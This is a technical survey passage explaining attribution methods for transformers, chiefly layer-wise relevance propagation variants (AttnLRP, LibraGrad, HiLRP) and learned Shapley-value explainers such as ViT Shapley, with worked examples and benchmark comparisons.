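Chefer and colleagues divided the model's output among the inputs of each layer, but they used the resulting relevance only to weight attention maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, continues this division down to the pixels or words and uses their shares as the attribution. It splits the score of one class among the neurons of the last layer according to what each contributed, then splits each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass.

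Let $R_i^{(l)}$ be the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. The conservation property requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

This resembles completeness, except that the scores add up to the output itself rather than to its difference from a baseline. If this property holds, a patch with a score of 2 accounts for half of an output of 4.

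### Dividing the output of one unit

A linear unit $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij} = w_{ij} x_i$ from its inputs, and perhaps a bias, to get its output $z_j$. The basic rule, called the ε-rule, divides the unit's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A unit with inputs (3, 2) and weights (2, −1) has contributions of 6 and −2 and an output of 4. If later layers give the unit a relevance of 4, equal to its output, its inputs receive 6 and −2. With a relevance of 10, they would receive 15 and −5.

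The shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. With a second input of 5 instead of 2, the contributions are 6 and −5 and the output is only 1, so a relevance of 4 turns into 24 and −20. In a deep network this produces noisy maps. The γ-rule reduces the noise by boosting the contributions that agree with the sign of the output. For a positive output,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k \left(z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^+\right)}\, R_j$$

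where $z^+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the first unit's contributions become 7.5 and −2. The inputs receive 5.45 and −1.45, which still add up to 4. In the nearly canceling case they receive 12 and −8. The rule favors positive evidence, and someone has to choose $\gamma$.

A bias also receives a share of the output. If the first unit had a bias of 1, its output would be 5, and the ε-rule would give 6 and −2 to the inputs and 1 to the bias. Bach and colleagues count the bias as an extra neuron, so the scores still add up to 5 when the bias is included, but the input scores alone add up to 4.

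### Rules for normalization, products and softmax

For a linear unit without a bias, relevance is simply the gradient times the input. It is tempting to use the same product everywhere, but this fails at normalization layers. Multiplying all the inputs of such a layer by the same positive number $c$ leaves its result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. If the output $f$ depends on $x$ only through the normalization, then $f(cx)$ does not change with $c$, and its derivative at $c = 1$ is zero:

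$$0 = \frac{d}{dc} f(cx)\Big|_{c=1} = \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of gradient times input, so the scores add up to 0 whatever the output is. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first entry of 0.6. The derivatives of that entry with respect to the two inputs are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplied by the inputs, they give scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 instead of 0.6.

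*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified layer normalization and attention heads as the main reasons gradients explain transformers badly. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the denominator of the normalization as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, the derivatives become 0.2 and 0, so the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct total. CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors, so the queries and keys that determined those weights receive none.

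Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, kept this treatment of normalization but added rules for the rest of the attention mechanism. When two activations multiply each other, each gets half of the relevance. This is their Shapley value with a baseline of zero, because removing either one makes the product zero. For the attention output $O = AV$, the weights receive

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

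and the values receive the same terms summed over $j$. Without the 2, each side would get the full amount and the total would double.

For the softmax, they replace the function by its linear approximation at the actual inputs. If inputs $x_i$ produce weights $s_i$, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Bigl(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

In the earlier softmax example, the inputs are 2, 1 and 0 and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1, the inputs receive 0.670, −0.245 and 0, which total 0.425. The other 0.575 goes to a bias term hidden in the approximation. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because a softmax turns inputs of zero into equal positive weights, so part of its output does not come from its inputs.

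Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, either by spreading the bias's share evenly over the inputs or by passing each weight's relevance directly to its input. Both can assign relevance to an input that equals zero, and the next ε-rule then divides by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried these methods on the language model LLaMa 2, the scores reached about ±10¹⁵. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

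### AttnLRP on language and vision models

To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input in both orders, as Chefer and colleagues had done, and computed the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. For question answering, they instead tested plausibility by measuring how often the highest-scored token was part of the correct answer in the text.

| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet | LLaMa 2, IMDb | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
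|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GenAtt | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

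AttnLRP did best or tied for best in every column. On images, most of its advantage over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules for attention added only 0.13, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in standard vision models when speed matters. They did not use the γ-rule for language models, whose maps showed little visible noise, so the gains there come from the new rules. The largest gain was on Mixtral, which routes each token through a few of several expert subnetworks and weights them with an additional softmax.

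LRP also scores the neurons inside the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and one highly relevant neuron responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and amplified another that had been relevant to a prediction about sweets. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This intervention tests the scores, though on only one example.

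*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's product rule depends on how the multiplication is grouped. For example, if a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule first splits the result, 24, into 12 for the bracket and 12 for the 4. It then splits the bracket's 12 equally, so the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If the model computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Treating all three as a single product would give 8 each. The function is the same in every case, so the differences come only from how the program is written.

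In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. Linear attention omits the softmax, so $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal. You et al. built both groupings with the same weights and ran them on images of handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. CP-LRP's approach avoids this problem if all relevance goes to $V$, because both groupings then give the same scores.

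They also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT. On short movie-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, and most of the difference came from the middle and later layers. On full IMDb reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The lower correlation may not count much against AttnLRP, because leave-one-out is a weak standard. It did worse than both methods in the same study's removal test, which again compared the two orders of removal. On the short sentences, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On the long reviews, the scores were 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14.

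### LibraGrad: correcting the gradients

If normalization and products are what spoil gradients, one can repair the gradients and keep using ordinary gradient methods. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, worked this out for vision transformers. They start from a version of completeness that counts the biases $b_i$ as well as the inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} + \sum_i b_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

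Older convolutional networks satisfy this equation almost everywhere because they are linear around any input. Mehri and colleagues prove that the equation continues to hold when such layers follow one another or a residual connection adds them. But multiplying two parts that each satisfy it makes the right-hand side $2f(x)$, and dividing one by the other makes it 0.

LibraGrad alters only the backward pass, so the prediction is unchanged. Like CP-LRP, it treats the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalization as constants. Activation functions such as GELU multiply their input by a gate, a number that depends on that input, and LibraGrad treats this gate as a constant too. Where two learned branches are multiplied together, it halves the gradient of each.

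These corrections improved the average deletion results of every gradient method tested across seven large vision models. In this version of the test, higher is better and random attribution scores get 25.4. Gradient times input rose from 30.7 to 45.1, about level with AttnLRP's 44.9, and GenAtt rose from 48.7 to 51.5. FullGrad+ did best, rising from 40.6 to 64.2. It sums gradient times input over all starting layers, as PLUS does, and includes the biases. On one model, its score fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the normalization correction, to 65.2 without the attention correction, and by only 0.2 points without the biases.

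Mehri and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the scores was from the model's output. The error was 0.0 for their corrected FullGrad, which starts from the input alone. FullGrad+, the most faithful method in their tests, adds maps from many layers, so its total generally doesn't equal the output. This means it generally doesn't conserve relevance, although the gradients it uses do.

### HiLRP: four operations for many architectures

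AttnLRP's rules were written for models like the plain ViT, where every patch can attend to every other patch and the grid stays the same size. Many newer vision models are hierarchical and merge patches in deeper layers. Swin restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between layers. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values. EfficientViT uses linear attention, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention. If an LRP implementation has no rule for one of these steps, it falls back on the ordinary gradient, and the relevance can then cancel to zero at a normalization layer.

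Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, argue that these models mostly rearrange the same four types of operation, so four rules are enough.

| Operation | Examples | HiLRP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections, convolutions, pooling | γ-rule |
| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values, linear attention | Hold one factor constant and send all relevance through the other |
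| Normalization or gate | Softmax, layer normalization, the denominator in linear attention | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads, cutting windows, shifting tokens | Return each score to the place the number came from |

If each step preserves the total, so does any sequence of steps. A developer can cover a new model by labeling each of its modules with one of the four types, without a new derivation.

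Patch merging shows how the reduction works. Swin takes a 2 × 2 block of tokens with $d$ numbers each, joins them into one vector of $4d$ numbers, normalizes it and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$:

$$y = W\,\phi\bigl([a_1;\, a_2;\, a_3;\, a_4]\bigr)$$

Joining the tokens is reindexing, $\phi$ is a normalization and $W$ is a linear map. Suppose each of the four tokens holds a single number, and they contribute 2, 2, 0 and −1 to a merged output of 3. With $\gamma = 0.25$, each positive contribution grows to 2.5, and a relevance of 3 splits into 1.875, 1.875, 0 and −0.75. Each share returns to its token. A convolution that shrinks the grid works the same way, except that its neighborhoods can overlap, so a token's relevance is the sum of its shares from every output it contributed to.

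Passing relevance back through shifted windows is even easier. Swin rolls the token grid by a few positions, cuts it into windows, applies attention inside each window and rolls the grid back. Rolling and cutting only move numbers around, so relevance returns by reversing those moves. If a token moved from position 5 to position 2, its relevance moves from 2 back to 5.

Some normalization layers in a widely used library of vision models bypass the usual way of installing an LRP rule, which can set the relevance to zero without an error message. HiLRP therefore checks every normalization layer and stops if one has run without its rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a different way to get the same generality. DynamicLRP attaches its rules to elementary operations instead of whole modules, using the graph of these operations that automatic differentiation software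 already records.

### How much relevance reaches the pixels

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP that uses gradients where rules are missing. They ran both on 100 images and added up the scores at the input. A sum of 1 means the scores account for the whole output. They also reported the Pointing Game, the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

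| Model | Naive AttnLRP: sum | Naive AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The naive scores add up to three times the output on one model and to zero on the other four. Their maps often point to the object anyway, because scores that cancel each other out still have a highest point. A localization test alone would therefore not have revealed the incorrect totals.

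HiLRP's sums are better but still far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the output is missing from the sum, so a pixel's score can't be read as its share of the prediction. The proofs establish conservation only for individual operations, and only up to the shares taken by biases and by $\varepsilon$. Numerical checks agree with the proofs. Patch merging, for instance, kept the total to within about 3 parts in 10¹⁶. For whole pretrained models, Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only at the token level. They attribute the loss at the pixels to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions.

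That explanation seems incomplete. As the linear unit above shows, the γ-rule preserves the total for any $\gamma$ when there is no bias, so biases are a likely cause of the loss. On EfficientViT-B2, the sum also grows sharply as $\gamma$ approaches zero, which the rule alone would not cause. The position encoding is another possible cause of the loss. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore it, which violates conservation.

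Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP's treatment of attention because, in their ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues present conservation as a central property of AttnLRP, but they claim it strictly only for products and normalization. For the softmax, they acknowledge that the hidden bias absorbs relevance, and they count that share as preserved. The 0.29 includes only the relevance that continues to the inputs, so it doesn't contradict their claim. It is also the more useful number for someone reading a heatmap, since the bias's share doesn't appear on the map.

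LibraGrad's measurements show the opposite. AttnLRP's total was closer to the output than CP-LRP's on all seven models, with an average error of 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216.1 for CP-LRP. Differences in implementation may explain the conflict. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early CP-LRP code applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLPs. HiLRP also has a rule for the activation functions in the MLPs. How well a method conserves the output can therefore depend as much on the details of its code as on its softmax rule.

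HiLRP's choice weakens localization on the plain ViT-B, where HiLRP scored 0.70 in the Pointing Game against 0.78 for AttnLRP. With 100 images, a gap this size could be chance, but Nishankar and colleagues also found in their ablation that the softmax rule localizes better on this model. On DeiT-B, another plain vision transformer, HiLRP scored higher than AttnLRP, with 0.90 against 0.84. The four rules don't fully cover MobileViT-v2, which normalizes over the whole picture at once and so makes every location depend on all the others. Nishankar and colleagues found no satisfactory rule for this step.

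Nishankar and colleagues ran two further tests that don't depend on the sums. When they shifted images by whole windows, HiLRP's maps for a small Swin model moved with the picture, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, versus 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. They also compared several methods with Shapley values for segments of 50 images, estimated from 64 random orders per image. The table gives the rank correlations.

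| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

The margin of error is about 0.06 for each figure. HiLRP is clearly better than Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2, where Grad-CAM lacks the spatial feature map it needs. On the other two models, the gap between the two methods is small enough to be noise, though both agree with the Shapley values better than the gradient methods do. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether HiLRP's better sums also lead to a better ranking of the image's parts than AttnLRP's.

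## ViT Shapley: a vision transformer trained to score image patches

HiLRP's scores agree only moderately with Shapley values, but even estimating Shapley values with KernelSHAP is too slow to be practical for a ViT. In 2022, Covert and colleagues trained a second ViT, called the explainer, to estimate them in a single run. Their method, ViT Shapley, also uses the target classifier and a copy of it that can handle missing patches. The explainer learns from the copy's outputs.

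### Removing patches inside the attention layers

Shapley values require the model's output for images with missing patches. Painting a patch gray leaves its token in place, and the other tokens still attend to it. But a transformer accepts any number of tokens, so one could simply leave out the tokens of the missing patches. Attention masking has the same effect and keeps the number of tokens fixed, which makes it easier to process many images together. In every layer, it replaces the scores of held-out tokens with a huge negative number before the softmax, so that their weights become zero. With $s_j = 1$ for a visible token and $s_j = 0$ for a held-out one, the weights are

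$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{h})}{\sum_m s_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{h})}$$

In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we hold out the first token, the weights become 0, 0.73 and 0.27, which still add up to 1. Deleting the first weight after the softmax would leave 0.24 and 0.09, and the receiving token would get a much weaker signal. The mask has to apply in every layer, because information from a held-out patch could otherwise reach the class token through neighboring patches.

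### A copy of the classifier for partial images

A classifier trained only on complete images may give arbitrary outputs for partial ones. Covert and colleagues tested this by removing random patches in several ways and measuring how much the predictions changed. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods had little effect. With more missing, the predictions diverged from those for the full image unless the classifier had been fine-tuned on randomly masked images. Setting patches to zero during fine-tuning worked about as well as attention masking, so fine-tuning on masked images mattered more than how they were masked.

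ViT Shapley therefore fine-tunes a copy $g$ of the classifier $f$. For each training image, it draws a number of visible patches between 0 and 196, picks that many at random, and trains the copy to reproduce the classifier's prediction for the full image:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_S \Bigl[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr) \Bigr], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

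Here $x_S$ is the image with only the patches in $S$ visible. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more.

The copy can't match every full-image prediction, because many images share the same visible patches and it has to give all of them the same output $q$. The average loss over these images is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,q) \,\big|\, x_S\bigr] = \text{constant} - \sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(x) \,\big|\, x_S\bigr] \log q_y$$

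The constant doesn't depend on $q$, and the remaining term is smallest when $q_y$ equals $\mathbb{E}[f_y(x) \mid x_S]$. The best copy therefore outputs the classifier's average prediction over images that fit the visible patches. If a patch of brown fur appears in two equally likely images, and the classifier gives "dog" 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, the best copy gives "dog" 0.6 when it sees only that patch.

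This amounts to filling in missing parts from similar examples. As with tables, a part the classifier ignores can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the classifier uses. ViT Shapley highlighted the face of a man holding a tench, a kind of fish, and Covert and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies on such background clues. They may be right, but the map alone can't show whether the classifier uses the face or only its copy does, by inferring the fish from it.

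### Learning Shapley values without examples of them

An obvious way to train an explainer is to compute Shapley values for many images and have the network imitate them, but that would take far too long. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way around this. KernelSHAP solves a separate weighted regression for every input. FastSHAP instead trains one network whose scores minimize the same regression error across all inputs:

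$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{S} \Bigl[ \Bigl( v_{xy}(S) - v_{xy}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x, y; \theta) \Bigr)^2 \Bigr]$$

In ViT Shapley, $v_{xy}(S)$ is the copy's probability for class $y$ when only the patches in $S$ are visible. Training draws coalitions $S$ with probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights. The scores must add up to $v_{xy}(N) - v_{xy}(\varnothing)$, where $N$ is the set of all patches. If the network's raw scores don't add up to this total, a final step divides the difference equally among them. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the scores closer to the true Shapley values.

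The "not bad" example shows why the loss works. The sentiment model's outputs were 0 for neither word, −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and 0.4 for both. Suppose an untrained explainer gives both words a score of 0. The scores must total 0.4, so the correction raises each to 0.2. For the coalition "not", the explainer predicts 0.2 while the model's output is −0.2, a squared error of 0.16. For "bad", it predicts 0.2 while the output is −0.8, a squared error of 1. The average loss is 0.58.

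Because the total is fixed, raising the score of "not" by $t$ lowers the score of "bad" by $t$. The loss becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.4 + t)^2 + (1 - t)^2\bigr]$$

Its slope is $2t - 0.6$, so the minimum is at $t = 0.3$. The scores are then 0.5 and −0.1, which are the Shapley values, although the calculation used only the model's four outputs. The loss there is 0.49 rather than 0, because no pair of scores can reproduce an effect that needs both words.

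A single coalition would be misleading. The coalition "not" alone would move $t$ to −0.4 and "bad" alone would move it to 1, and only their average is right. To reduce this noise, training draws each coalition together with its complement, the parts it leaves out. What the explainer learns from one image's coalitions also carries over to similar images. On three tables with 12 to 96 columns, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

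### The explainer

FastSHAP works with any network that can output the scores. Covert and colleagues used a ViT of the same size as the classifier and started it from the copy trained on masked images, which had already learned useful visual features. They replaced the classification layer with one more attention block and three fully connected layers. These turn each patch token into one score per class, so with 196 patches and ten classes, the network outputs 1,960 scores at once. The class token stays in the network, but the method discards its scores.

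In a comparison of designs, this version reached a test loss of 4.318, compared with 4.339 when the pretrained layers were frozen, 4.341 for a ViT trained from scratch, and 4.338 for a convolutional network called a U-Net. These small differences are hard to interpret because, as in the two-word example, some loss would remain even with perfect Shapley values, and nobody knows how much that is here.

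Covert and colleagues also proved a bound on the average error. For $d$ patches,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\phi_{\text{explainer}} - \phi_{\text{Shapley}}\|_2\bigr] \le \sqrt{2 H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\bigr)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. The proof treats the loss as a bowl over all possible scores. The bowl has at least a certain curvature in every direction, so scores with nearly the lowest loss must lie near the bottom. In the two-word example, the starting scores of 0.2 and 0.2 have an excess loss of 0.58 − 0.49 = 0.09. The bound is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.09} = 0.42$, which is exactly their distance from 0.5 and −0.1.

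The bound is looser with 196 patches. An excess loss of 0.01 allows an error of 0.34, which is large when the scores add up to at most 1. Since $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown, one can't calculate the bound for a real explainer, but one can still use the loss to compare two explainers for the same copy. The bound also applies to an average, so individual images can have larger errors. And it limits the distance to the copy's Shapley values, which may differ from those of the original classifier.

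### Results on photographs and X-rays

The main tests used ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal. The table shows insertion and deletion scores for the true class, averaged over 1,000 images. For MURA, these were X-rays that the model classified as abnormal.

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
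|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention* | | | | |
| Last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| *Gradients* | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| *Removal* | | | | |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
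| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| *Learned explainer* | | | | |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

"LRP" here means the method of Chefer and colleagues, not the later AttnLRP or HiLRP. ViT Shapley was best in every column, and its lead was largest for deletion on MURA, where it scored 0.307 against 0.537 for the best baseline, the plain gradient. The insertion scores on ImageNette hardly separate the methods, because the classifier recognizes these large objects from a few patches and even a random order reaches 0.951.

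Some baselines' scores depended heavily on how Covert and colleagues implemented them. When they took gradients at the patch vectors, SmoothGrad scored 0.942 for deletion on ImageNette, about the same as a random order. With gradients at the pixels, it scored 0.779, level with the best baseline. Their main comparison included only the worse version.

ViT Shapley also explains classes that the model did not predict. For MURA X-rays that the model classified as normal, inserting the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest for "abnormal" gave that class an average probability of 0.580. The average was 0.406 with RISE's ranking and 0.169 with a random order. On ImageNette, the average insertion score for the nine wrong classes was 0.093 for ViT Shapley, 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order.

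The faithfulness correlation was less informative. For the true class on ImageNette, ViT Shapley's correlation was 0.711, but most baselines were close to 0.70, including the version of SmoothGrad that did no better than chance on deletion. This is probably because these methods give patches only positive scores. Removing more patches raises the sum of the removed scores and usually lowers the output, so the sum correlates with the drop in output even if the ranking is poor. For wrong classes, whose probabilities tend to rise as the main object disappears, the same methods had correlations of about −0.68, while ViT Shapley, whose patch scores can be negative, reached 0.672.

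To test the estimates, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 ImageNette images. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs per image to match ViT Shapley's accuracy, or 40,000 if it paired each coalition with its complement. ViT Shapley's scores were still far from exact, with a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values for the true class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. The converged values also did better on deletion, scoring 0.589 against ViT Shapley's 0.691 (lower is better), so a more accurate explainer could improve on these results.

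ViT Shapley takes 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.2 seconds for RISE. Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA on two graphics cards. The ImageNette explainer needed about 30 million runs of the copy (9,469 training images, 32 coalitions per image and 100 passes through the data). KernelSHAP would need that many runs to explain about 250 images with the same accuracy, or about 760 images with pairing. The 30 million runs don't include fine-tuning the copy or running the explainer during training, but training an explainer still saves computation for anyone who wants explanations of this quality for thousands of images.

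### The retraining test and its leak

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another test of attributions, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, ROAR removes the highest-scored parts of all training and test images, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures its accuracy. The more important the removed parts were, the lower the accuracy should be. Retraining ensures that accuracy doesn't fall merely because the classifier wasn't trained on images with missing parts.

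Covert and colleagues ran four versions of the test on ImageNette, which differ in the network that classifies the incomplete images.

| Network that classifies the incomplete images | ViT Shapley's result |
|---|---|
| The masked-trained copy | Best |
| A separate network trained on random masks | Best |
| A network retrained on each method's masked images | Worse than several baselines |
| The same, but without position embeddings | Best while few patches are missing |

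The third result probably arises because the holes contain information. A method that removes exactly the patches showing a parachute leaves a parachute-shaped hole, which a retrained classifier can learn to recognize. A worse method leaves scattered holes that reveal less. This leakage may have been especially large here because the maps explained the true class, so the holes depended on the correct answer even in the test images.

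Without position embeddings, a ViT can't reconstruct the shape of the area where patches were removed. ViT Shapley's recovery in the fourth version fits this explanation, though removing the embeddings also changes what the classifier can learn from the visible patches. When Covert and colleagues instead inserted patches, starting with the highest-scored, ViT Shapley was best in all four versions of the test.

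### Whether the tests favor a method trained on removal

The explainer learns to predict how the copy's output changes when patches are removed. The insertion, deletion and faithfulness tests also measure the same copy's output with patches removed. The faithfulness correlation is especially close to the training loss, since both compare sums of patch scores with the copy's outputs for random subsets of patches. Attention and gradient methods aren't trained this way, so some of ViT Shapley's lead comes from the similarity between its training and the tests.

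RISE and leave-one-out also work by removal, but Covert and colleagues computed both methods' scores by setting pixels to zero, while the tests used attention masking. This put the two methods at a disadvantage, because their scores were based on a different kind of removal from the one tested. Running RISE with attention masking on the copy would have been a fairer comparison.

The second version of the retraining test partly answers this objection. It used a separate network that was not used to train the explainer, and ViT Shapley still did best. But that network had also trained on random masks, so the result may not hold for other ways of removing patches. If a patch's importance is defined as the effect of removing it, these tests do measure importance, and the evidence for ViT Shapley is strong. They are weaker evidence that its maps show what the original classifier uses, because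 the scoring did not involve that classifier. AHA, a more recent explainer, trains directly on the insertion and deletion tests.

### One explainer for several tasks

ViT Shapley's main practical drawback is that every new classifier needs its own copy and its own explainer. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with a Transferable Vision Explainer (*TVE*). Many classifiers share a pretrained encoder $G$, which turns an image into a vector, and differ only in the small output layer $H_t$ for task $t$, so they train the explainer once for the encoder and use the output layer to adapt its results to each task.

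For a patch $z$ of an image $x$, let $n(z)$ be the patch together with its neighbors. The explainer learns to predict two vectors, which Wang and colleagues call the meta-attribution:

$$\mathbf{g}_z = G(\text{only } n(z) \text{ visible}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_z = G(\text{everything except } n(z) \text{ visible})$$

Neither vector depends on the task. To explain class $y$, one feeds both into the task's output layer and takes the difference of the logarithms:

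$$\phi_z = \log H_t(\mathbf{g}_z; y) - \log H_t(\mathbf{h}_z; y)$$

If the output layer gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for the neighborhood alone and 0.3 for the rest of the image, the patch's score is log 2 = 0.69. If the two probabilities are reversed, the score is −0.69. The formula comes from averaging the neighborhood's effect over only two cases, one with the rest of the image hidden and one with it visible. The formula is much simpler than the one for a Shapley value, and the scores do not add up to the output.

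*TVE* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, compares the transferable explainer with ViT Shapley on three tasks, with both trained only on ImageNet. Removing the highest-scored patches lowered a standard ViT's output on ImageNette by an average of 0.33 for the transferable explainer and 0.25 for ViT Shapley. Removing the lowest-scored patches, which should change little, lowered it by 0.19 and 0.25, respectively. These gaps are smaller than the reported spreads of 0.12 to 0.16, but the transferable explainer did better in nearly all combinations of task and model.

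This comparison shows that ViT Shapley transfers less well. It doesn't show that ViT Shapley would do worse if trained on the task, as Covert and colleagues intended. The other baselines were also weak. In *TVE*, KernelSHAP used only 25 samples per image and RISE only 50, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had used thousands of masks for RISE. Classifiers with a different encoder would still need a new explainer.

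A second approach uses no separate explainer. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for the class names. The paper also applies this comparison to the patch tokens, so every patch gets a score for every class. An ordinary CLIP classifier gives poor patch scores because nothing in its training makes them meaningful.

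They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet twice, once only to classify and once to classify and also match KernelSHAP's scores. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives a list of weight changes, the explainability vector. They then added this vector, scaled by 0.7, to classifiers for other tasks:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{task}} + 0.7\,\bigl(\theta_{\text{ImageNet, with explanations}} - \theta_{\text{ImageNet}}\bigr)$$

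The addition takes less than a second and needs no explanations for the new task. It works only if all the models start from the same CLIP checkpoint and keep the comparison with class names, so that their weights correspond.

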